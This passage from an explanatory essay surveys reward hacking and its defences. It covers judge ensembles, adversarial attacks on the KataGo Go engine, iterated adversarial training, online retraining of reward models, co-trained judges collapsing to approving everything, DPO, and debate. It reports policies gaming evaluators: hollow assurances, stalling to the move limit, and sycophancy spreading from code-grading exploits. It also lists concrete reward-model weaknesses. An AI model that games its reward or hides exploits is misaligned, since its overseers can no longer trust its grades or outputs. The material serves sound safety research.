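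*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes mathematically what happens as an ensemble of reward models grows. If the models' errors average out to zero, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is optimal for the biased average.

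### A panel of different language models

The ensemble members in those experiments all came from the same model family. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a more varied panel. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator was shown each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

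At first the policy served as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the true answers determined the reward. But when Rentschler and Roberts kept training, the reward continued to rise while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer over and over.

They then added frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral families and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again fell after an initial improvement while the reward kept increasing, because the policy had learned formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

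Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule, so this failure is more significant. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and one gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 31%. One firm objection therefore lowers the reward a lot. But the panel consisted of small models, one of which was the policy itself. A panel of stronger, fully independent judges might have lasted longer.

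Judges can also share unjustified doubts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when LLM judges supply the reward, these shared doubts lead the trained model to refuse, and that using a panel of judges doesn't prevent this. Taking the minimum of the panel's scores would presumably make it worse, since one doubtful judge would be enough to lower the reward.

### When an ensemble is worth its cost

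Every member has to score every answer, so a panel of five takes about five times as much compute as one similar judge. The extra compute is easiest to justify for small or noisy reward models, whose errors differ a lot. Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. Coste and colleagues saw a clear improvement from three members to four but usually little from four to five.

For LLM judges, the money for a panel may be better spent on one good judge. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average of nine equally accurate judges has about 46% of one judge's error variance. On ordinary answers, a single judge whose typical error is a third smaller does just as well. But a lone judge may have a flaw that a policy can exploit and that the other judges on a panel would catch.

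*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less compute because its members share a single network, except for separate final layers. It uses the members' minimum score. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions other ways to save compute, such as merging several reward models by averaging their weights, and cites a comparison in which small add-on sets of weights for each member worked better than separate final layers. But members built on one shared network can't differ in their pretraining, which was the more useful kind of difference in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

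Kohli also found evidence that choosing judges from different companies helps little. In his main test, judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, and judges from different families 0.39. The pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

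It helps more to measure which judges make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried to improve them by replacing at most two members. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, even though they had replaced judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with judges ranked 15th or lower. These gains may be somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items.

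People are another source of diversity. Kohli estimates that ten human raters would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence and explanation tests, though this treats the raters as interchangeable. Reducing the correlation among his nine LLM judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to only 3.5.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers may help more than adding several judges. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but showed the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined slightly with answers to only 1%, whereas it had collapsed with the panel of four.

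## Retraining a Go engine against each new exploit

An ensemble can't remove an error that all its members share, but retraining might, once someone has found the error. After Wang and colleagues reported the cyclic attack, KataGo's developers began training the engine on ring-shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues then tested whether this made KataGo safe, and tried a more thorough version of the same idea themselves. (Their third defence, the transformer engine, also lost to ring attacks.)

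Retraining should work well in Go. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas a language model's answer can contain any text. The rules determine who won, so every successful attack gives the value head a correct label to learn from. Go is also zero-sum, so perfect play can't be exploited and an engine has no fundamental need to trade ordinary strength for robustness, as image classifiers may have to. Finally, the developers knew which attack they were defending against, and the cyclic attack is consistent enough that a person can explain to a novice how to stop it.

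### What would count as a robust engine

Any Go engine that plays imperfectly can lose to some opponent, so Tseng and colleagues propose three standards more useful than never losing.

- **Human robustness.** The engine shouldn't lose through blunders that a person would avoid. Imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the engine's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The engine fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The observer only chooses when the person steps in, so the person doesn't have to be the better player overall.
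- **Training-compute robustness.** This is the least compute that anyone would need to train an attacker that wins a given share of games, using no more compute per move than the engine does. For a 50% win rate it can't exceed the engine's own training compute, because a second copy of the engine would win half the games. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since a cheaper attack may exist.
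- **Inference-compute robustness.** This is how quickly the engine's win rate rises as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also match the engine against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. If the engine needs more search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, search is a poor remedy.

KataGo's original blunder fails the first standard badly, since even a beginner might have saved the ring by capturing the weak stones inside it.

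### KataGo's training on ring positions

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, so that its value head could learn how such positions turn out. Go players online found other kinds of ring, which the developers added, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Retraining stopped the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, while the undefended network had lost every such game. But Wang and colleagues then resumed the attacker's training against the May 2023 network, and the updated attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

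Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker for several more months, regularly switching its opponent to the latest KataGo network. By the end it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which had done about three times as much training on ring positions as the May version. The attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that KataGo's training had left it fewer ways to win.

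In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack as well. The attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained the retuned 2023 attacker further against the May 2024 network. It learned to form a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games. Even when KataGo used 65,536 visits, a thousand times more than it needs to be superhuman, the attacker won 56% of games.

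| KataGo network | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retuned ring | not reported | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | not reported | not reported |
| May 2024 | Large oblong ring | not reported | 75% | 56% |

The large-ring attacker also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against a later network. The December network was therefore easier to exploit than the earlier figure of 27% suggested. People could also use both attacks. Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the first attack, but he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the large-ring attack.

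### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, by training an attacker against the December 2023 network. They started from a much earlier version of the original attacker that hadn't yet learned to build rings.

KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker arranges this so that one of its dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses a large area. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. The sacrifice would have gained KataGo nothing even if the recapture had been legal.

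In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer suggests that the network has probably learned that this shape is safe and missed the rare exception. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the stones were played in a different order. The rule almost never affects the result, and changing it doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions.

The mistake becomes apparent after only two or three moves, so search finds it much more easily than a threat to a ring. The attack weakens sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Adding examples to the training games also worked, and the May 2024 network won all 200 of its test games against this attacker at 512 visits. Older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so training on rings probably didn't cause the flaw.

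(The attacker briefly learned to exploit its own training, too. It dragged out games until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked won but weren't. Counting these games as losses cut them from 59% to 22% of the total, and making them worse than any ordinary loss eliminated them.)

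### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training in small amounts, and only after someone had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a defender would do better if it faced a series of attackers and spent much more of its training on them. They used *iterated adversarial training*, which alternates between training the attacker and training the defender.

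Tseng and colleagues began with the original attacker and the undefended KataGo network from 2022. In each round, the defender trained first. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to learn to beat the attack without forgetting how to play normal Go. When its win rate stopped rising, they froze it and trained the attacker against it, usually giving the defender very little search at first and more as the attacker improved. The improved attacker then became the defender's opponent in the next round.

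In every round, the defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, although it rarely reached 100%. The final defender also beat all the earlier attackers. The training made it somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of games against it, a gap of roughly 100 rating points, but the defender was still clearly superhuman.

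Tseng and colleagues then attacked the final defender by training the latest attacker for one more round and training two new attackers that had never faced the earlier defenders.

| Attack on the final defender | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | not reported | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| New "atari" attacker | 81% | 4% | not reported | 5% |
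| New stalling attacker | 91% | 5% | not reported | 9% |

The paper's headline figure for the ninth-round attacker is a 90% win rate, but the paper doesn't say how many visits the engine used. It must have been fewer than 4,096, because the attacker won 59% at that number. The attacker had trained against at most 512 visits, so its success at 65,536 is striking.

All three attackers use rings. The ninth-round attacker puts a small diamond of four stones inside the ring. The atari attacker gets the defender to build its ring partly out of *bamboo joints*, pairs of stones with a gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the defender can play in the other. At the end, the attacker threatens to split a joint, and the defender uses up the ring's last spare liberty by connecting it. The attack is named after the many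 stones it leaves in *atari*, which means the defender could capture them on its next move. Capturing one would have saved the ring.

The stalling attacker passes for its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page of these games, notes that changing one of KataGo's passing settings defeats this attacker. The researchers suspect that an attacker trained against the changed setting would just have learned a different ring attack.

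The two new attackers normally used 600 visits, but both still won most of their games with 64 visits against a defender using 512, so they weren't winning simply by searching more. Giving the defender more search worked well against them, and by this measure the retraining was a partial success. Extra search helped much less against the ninth-round attacker. The defender needed more search to beat that attacker than to beat a superhuman copy of itself.

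A failed attack also didn't show that a defender was safe. In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did badly against a defender using 16 or more visits. But the ninth-round attacker beat all the defenders, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck refining a weak strategy. The same could be true of the two new attackers that failed at high visit counts. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a long time before it suddenly began to win.

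### The cost of attacking and defending

The last column of the table suggests that attacking takes relatively little compute. Beating the final defender by playing better Go takes much more. The original KataGo network won 66% of its games against that defender at 4,096 visits, but it took 77% as much compute to train as the defender did. The ninth-round attacker won nearly as often with 26% of the defender's training compute.

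However, these percentages are a misleading comparison of attack with defence, because most of the defender's compute went into learning Go. Of its 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 went to the original KataGo network and more than 6,300 to the attackers it trained against. Over all nine rounds, retraining the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, retraining the defender took 8 GPU-days and training the attacker took 1,195.

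The same is true of KataGo's own defence. Producing the large-ring attacker from the original one took about 8% of the compute that KataGo used between December 2022 and May 2024. But nearly all of KataGo's compute in that period went to ordinary self-play. If 0.3% of it went to games that started from ring positions, the defence took about 55 GPU-days, while the final stage of the attacker's training alone took 293.

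Blocking a known exploit takes far less work than finding it. *Adversarial policies in Go* calls defending against any fixed attack "quick and easy" and treats this as the one encouraging result. Tseng and colleagues still conclude that the balance favours attackers. This seems right for a defender that must be safe before it is attacked, because it has to find exploits as well as fix them, while the attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

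Retraining increased the compute needed for a strong attack. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker took 7,337 GPU-days, including all the earlier rounds, and won 59%. But retraining gave little protection when the defender searched less. After about 500 GPU-days, the atari attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits, faster progress than the original attacker had made against an undefended engine.

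### Why the defender didn't learn the general rule

A person who understands one ring attack can stop nearly all of them. The nine rounds of attackers differed mostly in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly affect how a person should respond. The defender, however, had to learn these variations more or less separately.

The KataGo developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* points out that rings can vary in many ways. A ring can be large or small and may or may not contain an *eye*, an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive. The stones inside can be safe, doomed or somewhere in between, and each group can have a different number of liberties. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them, and what the network learns there doesn't carry over well enough to rings. An attacker needs only one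 variation that the network misjudges, and has little reason to look for others after finding it.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview published in March 2026, KataGo's creator describes a rule of thumb that can fail when a group forms a ring. A group with two real eyes can't be captured, and the rule says an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that look false by this rule. Wu says people can also find this confusing at first, but usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

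The defenders had evidently learned something general about rings rather than only memorizing examples, but not enough to handle a new variation reliably. The final defender won about 95% of games at 4,096 visits against the two new ring attackers, neither of which it had trained on, while the undefended network lost 97% of games to the original attack. Over the first four rounds, the defenders also got better at beating the attacker that Tseng and colleagues had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but after that they stopped improving against it.

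Nine rounds may have been too few. Since known attacks take so little effort to block, Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go engine fully robust. The main obstacle is the effort needed to find them. One possible shortcut is *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs the network's internal activations during training, so nobody has to find a game that causes the same mistake. They also suggest methods that help the engine learn more from each attack, and defences that keep updating the engine while someone is attacking it. Such updates would remove an advantage all their attackers had, that of practising on a frozen opponent.

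### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the latest detailed account of KataGo's own defence, a podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. He expects that the network will still misjudge some large rings, because liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups can combine in so many ways.

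That is a developer's judgement, not a measured win rate. The May 2024 network is the most recent one that Tseng and colleagues report testing against a newly trained attacker. The old attackers had failed against it, but that gave little indication of how it would fare against a new one. In summer 2026, after Wu's interview appeared, KataGo moved to the transformer networks that AI Sensei describes, so his judgement may not apply to them.

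## Retraining reward models and judges while the policy learns

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training only after someone had found a new way to beat it. Developers who train a language model against a reward model can react much faster, because they control both. They can keep correcting the reward model while the language model is still learning, so that no exploit earns reward for long. Getting correct labels is harder than in Go, where the rules determine who won each finished game, because someone or something has to supply the correct grades for essays and medical advice.

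### One cycle of online training

A frozen reward model has usually learned from answers that the starting model wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like those examples, and the scores become less reliable. *Online* training updates the evaluator on the policy's latest answers. One cycle goes like this:

1. Train the policy against the current evaluator for a limited number of steps.
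2. Sample answers from the updated policy.
3. Get labels for these answers from a trusted source, such as people or an answer key.
4. Retrain the evaluator with the new labels.
5. Go on training the policy against the new evaluator.

Suppose a policy starts to invent citations because the reward model scores answers with citations higher. People who check the citations give these answers lower ratings, the reward model learns to do the same, and the next stage of training makes invented citations rarer.

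People can only correct an exploit that turns up in their sample. If a share s of the policy's answers contain it, the chance that m labelled answers include at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^m

If people label 200 randomly chosen answers, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one example of an exploit that appears in one answer per thousand, and an 87% chance if it appears in one per hundred. They will therefore tend to miss exploits while they are rare and see them once they are common enough to matter. This check works only if people label often. An exploit whose odds double with each round of training can spread to most answers within ten rounds, so labelling every tenth round would be far too late.

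### Does the evaluator only need to be right about the current policy?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that human feedback during training helps, but warns that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. One critic of the essay thinks this still overstates the problem. He argues that a reward model only needs to score the current policy's answers correctly, not every possible answer. Each batch of labels makes it safe to optimize a little further, and the next batch covers the answers that result. In his view, a determined attacker could always fool the reward model, but the policy never optimizes against one version for long enough to do so.

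The critic believes that an easily exploited reward model just needs more labels, and that larger models need fewer labels, so the problem should shrink over time.

Gleave agrees with much of this. Where people can judge the answers and keep supplying labels, he expects the worst outcome to be a policy that moves from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not dangerous. But he thinks the number of labels needed could be a much bigger problem than the critic allows, because it might grow exponentially.

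Suppose an exploit can vary in 20 independent yes-or-no ways. If the reward model learns something general from each correction, 20 or so corrections might be enough. If it needs a separate correction for every combination, it needs 2^20, or about a million. With 40 ways, it needs about a trillion. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human preference, a large company could afford a million labels but not a trillion. Gleave points out that a reward model that needed a correction for every combination would be pointless, since people might as well grade the policy directly. The retrained Go engines fall between these two extremes.

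Gleave also points out that deliberate adversarial training has so far left models vulnerable, and sees no reason why the accidental kind that occurs in online training should do better. The comparison seems a little unfair, because a general defence has to work against every attacker, whereas the reward model only has to withstand a single policy whose answers the labellers can read.

His argument about superhuman skills is harder to answer. Current training on human feedback mostly brings out abilities that a model has already learned from text, which takes relatively few labels. Teaching it to do something better than any person can would take much more training, and therefore more labels than people could supply. The critic replies that a model may need to be smarter than the people who wrote its training text to predict them well, so bringing out existing abilities could be enough to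 get past human level. Neither claim has much evidence. But if people can't judge the work at all, they can't label it, and the critic's argument depends on some other source of trusted labels.

Gleave also worries that a period of rewarded bad behaviour could leave a lasting mark, such as a habit of hiding exploits, though the critic doubts this. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that exploits can have wider effects in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a "Hacker" policy to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model. After it learned to game the grading of code, it also became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter users or agree with them), although nothing had rewarded it for that. But because this policy was trained to find exploits, it had much more practice at exploitation than a policy would get with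 an evaluator that people keep correcting.

### Returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint

Gleave has suggested a scheme that would avoid lasting effects. Developers train the policy against the current reward model, collect human feedback on its answers and update the reward model as usual. They then discard the trained policy and retrain from the checkpoint before this round, using the updated reward model. They can repeat this until people approve of the result, and only then save a new checkpoint.

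Developers use the discarded policies only to find the reward model's weaknesses. If the labellers catch every exploit, the policy the developers keep has never been rewarded for one.

The rollback scheme would take more labels and computation than ordinary online training, and Gleave thinks measuring the difference would be useful. Suppose ordinary online training needs 10,000 labels to reach a certain quality and the rollback scheme needs 30,000. Never rewarding a known exploit would then take three times as many labels, an increase Gleave calls a "robustness tax". A small increase would suggest that exploitable reward models are only a nuisance.

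The critic asks what rollback would achieve, since he thinks the brief rewards do no harm. Researchers could find out by training two policies to the same quality, one with rollback and one without, and comparing how they behave on very different tasks. Rollback also has a weakness, because developers who keep trying until people approve favour policies whose faults people don't notice. Companies do the same when they repeat an audit until a model passes.

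### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well repeated updates work. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as the gold standard; theirs had 7 billion parameters.

In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. Wolf and colleagues used these choices to train a new reward model, which had 70 million parameters in most runs. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty that let the policy move far from the reference policy. They ran nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

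In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at that distance. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, but little improved after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

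The reward model did best when it trained on the labels from all the rounds so far. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons gave it no more data than in the first round, but still worked far better than stopping after one round. Labels on the trained policy's answers were evidently more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's answers. This is good evidence for the critic's view that the reward model mainly needs to be right about what the policy currently does.

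The policy's starting point also made a large difference. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth. With the labels combined in the same way, policies restarted from the original model improved every round. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy's weights before and after training gave steady improvement, but the worst runs didn't recover.

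A better reward model doesn't automatically repair a policy that has exploited an earlier one. This gives some support to Gleave's worry about lasting effects, but the explanation may be mundane. Wolf and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after so much training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy still produces, and a policy stuck on one kind of bad answer rarely produces good ones. They did not find that the policy had learned to hide anything.

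The experiment also comes closest to testing rollback, although it returned to the original model each time rather than to the last approved checkpoint. Restarting from the original model is safe but limits progress, because the policy has to relearn everything every round.

All the labels came from a gold model that was right by definition, so the experiment shows how retraining works with perfect labellers. Even with perfect labels, repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimized against it gives the same reward model again. A known theorem guarantees fast convergence to such a model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers, which isn't generally true in reinforcement learning. For example, if two answers score 1.00 and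 1.01, a tiny correction to the reward model can reverse their order and shift the policy from one to the other.

### Finding exploits before the policy does

Developers can also train an attacker to look for exploits first, correct the reward model, and then freeze it while the real policy trains. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this at Nvidia without any human labels. They trained an attacking policy of 8 billion parameters to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores badly. As long as the first model's score r₁ was above its average for ordinary answers, the attacker's reward was

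r₁ − λ · r₂

where r₂ is the second model's score and λ was between 8 and 12.

The attacker wrote answers that three leading reward models scored above ordinary answers. People agreed that the attacker's answers were worse in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% for a Nemotron model with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model failed to detect gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

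To correct their own reward models, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than one produced by the attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. In a separate test with a gold model, the best score policies reached improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that policies got worse later. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

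The corrective labels here rest on the assumption that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. The human ratings confirm that this is usually true, but the method misses errors that both models share. Suppose λ is 10. An answer that scores 1 with the first model and −2 with the second earns the attacker 21 points. A bad answer that fools both models, and scores 2 with each, earns −18. The attacker therefore learns to avoid exploits that the second model would also miss. Attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, since the retrained Go engines beat old attackers and then lost to new ones.

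In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) get their labels from the rule that a text should not score higher after someone damages it, for instance by adding typos or inserting an unrelated sentence. They trained reward models to follow this rule and then attacked them with up to 512 successive edits, trying to make a rejected answer outscore the preferred one.

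Protection against one kind of edit carried over poorly to some others. Training one reward model on word swaps chosen with the help of its own gradients cut the success rate of that attack from 95% to 68%. But a second attack, which used plausible replacement words suggested by a language model, still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although it needed more edits. Combining several kinds of training worked best overall but still left the second attack's success rate at 97%.

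The hardened reward models improved policies modestly. An LLM judge preferred the answers of policies trained with them in about 46% of comparisons, and those of policies trained with an ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%. The most heavily hardened reward model fitted ordinary preference data worse than the unhardened one, yet it produced a better policy. Tamber and colleagues' rule is easy to apply and almost always right, but it covers only damaged text, so it provides no labels for fluent answers that are wrong.

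### Training the evaluator and the policy together

The most extreme version of online training updates the evaluator at every step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for maths problems. Its reward model received the reference answer as input, and a program produced the corrective labels by extracting each solution's final answer and comparing it with the reference. In a test, about 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions because it often failed to recognize answers in an unusual format.

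At each step, the policy first learned from the reward model's scores. Hong and colleagues then picked one of its solutions that the program had accepted, had another language model turn it into a wrong solution, and trained the reward model to score the correct one higher. They report the average accuracy on five sets of maths problems for a policy with 1 billion parameters:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
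|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 42.7% |
| Checking program alone | 42.2% |

Updating the reward model turned a serious decline into an improvement. Yet its accuracy on a standard test stayed around 89.7%, close to the frozen model's starting accuracy of 89.4%. The updates must have fixed weaknesses that the test doesn't measure. It isn't obvious how, because the wrong solutions in the updates came from the other language model rather than from the policy's own exploits. Perhaps it was enough that the reward model kept changing.

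The table's last row shows that the checking program alone did almost as well, so the reward model added little to the labels that kept it accurate. Online updates would be most valuable where no such program exists, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on one.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also found that freezing the judge, called a verifier, lowered results on five benchmarks. The frozen verifier made more errors as the policy improved. When the verifier was not frozen, it was updated on samples that the method had filtered, so the updates could only be as good as the filter.

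Without any outside labels, co-training can fail completely. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to follow instructions and to judge whether it had followed them. A policy trained against a separate, frozen judge can raise its reward only by changing its answers, but when the policy and judge share weights, training can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. This model became so lenient that it approved nearly everything, and by step 400 its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can grade, had dropped from 73.9% to 55.1%.

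Dash and colleagues use the term "always-yes collapse" for a judge that learns to approve everything. To prevent it, they train the judge on examples with known correct labels, mix in older examples, and penalize blanket approval. The correct labels provide outside evidence of the judge's mistakes, which its own verdicts can't.

### How retraining can go wrong

Retraining does harm if the exploit also fools the labellers. The update then teaches the evaluator that the exploit deserves its high score. Bukharin and colleagues' results show how much the choice of labeller can matter. People judged 83% of the attacks on the smaller Nemotron model successful, but a Llama model with 405 billion parameters judged only 24% successful. Part of this difference comes from a stricter procedure, since the Llama model had to give the same verdict with the two answers in either order. But DeepSeek-R1, another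 language model, followed the same procedure and arrived at 71%. If the Llama model had supplied the corrective labels, many of the exploits would probably have survived. (The reward model under attack was itself built on a Llama model, so the two may share some blind spots.)

The FAR.AI essay warns that a policy may learn to trick people too. None of these retraining experiments tests this risk, because their labels came from gold models, programs or fixed rules. An evaluator retrained on corrections from gpt-oss-120b, for example, would have learned to reward answers that invent usage rules.

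An evaluator can also forget old exploits once the policy stops producing them, which lets the policy return to them later. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is real but fairly small over four rounds, since a reward model trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons did slightly better than one trained on the same number of comparisons that were all new. The usual remedy is to keep the old examples in the training data, but training the reward model then takes more compute every round.

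Retraining is also difficult because the policy produces the evaluator's training data. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a model to write programs and to judge them, using reliable labels that come from running the programs on tests. The judge earned a reward when its score for a program was close to the test result. If its training included pairs in which both programs were wrong, the model could start to write empty programs, which are very easy to recognize as wrong, so the judge was accurate even though the programs were worthless. Good labels are therefore not enough if the policy can benefit from making its outputs easy to judge. A milder version of this problem occurs when the policy's answers all become alike, because labellers comparing two nearly identical answers can teach the evaluator very little.

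### Methods without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model, which might seem to make the whole problem disappear. The best known is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which the critic mentioned as a possible way out. It starts from the usual goal of maximizing the score minus β times the KL divergence from a starting model π₀. The policy that does this best is

π(answer) = π₀(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

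where r is the score and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

r(answer) = β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + β · log Z

The Z term cancels because the formula for human preferences uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Developers can therefore put the first term into that formula and adjust the policy until it predicts which answers people preferred. The policy then also acts as the reward model, with the change in an answer's probability as its score, so developers don't train a separate one.

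This implicit reward model can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has to predict an 88% chance that people prefer answer A to answer B. This requires a score difference of 2, so training has to raise the odds of A against B by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The comparison restricts only the ratio between these two answers, so such a large change can easily raise the probability of some bad answers that nobody compared.

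*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that quality rises and then falls under direct methods too. Gleave had already suspected, when the critic raised DPO, that the method made reward hacking implicit without eliminating it. Direct methods in their basic form do have one advantage, because the policy learns from a fixed set of answers and doesn't search for new ones that score well. This may be why Cundy and Gleave saw much less lying with a method of this kind. But a fixed set of preferences goes out of date as the policy changes, just as a frozen reward model does. Researchers have therefore developed online versions of DPO that repeatedly collect preferences on the policy's latest answers, and these versions need trusted labels as much as any reward model does.

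## Debate: training a critic to help the judge

Retraining an evaluator requires trusted labels, which nobody can supply for work that is too hard to grade. *Debate* leaves the judge unchanged and adds a second AI player, the critic, which is rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer is wrong. If the critic is as capable as the policy, the help it gives the judge improves as the policy does. This would be especially valuable if the gap account is right and judges become easier to game as policies become more capable relative to them. A critic can also give the judge information it lacks, whereas extra search in a Go engine consults the same value head more often.

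### Why a weak judge might be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to compete for a judge's verdict and used Go to explain the idea. A novice can't tell whether a superhuman engine has chosen a good move, but can ask another copy of the engine for its best reply, let the two copies play until the game ends, and count the score.

The same trick works for some questions that are too big to check directly. Suppose a player claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^100 (about 10^30). The judge asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. After 100 halvings the dispute is about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

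Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. They treat the result as an analogy. Whether debate works in practice depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" with real players and judges.

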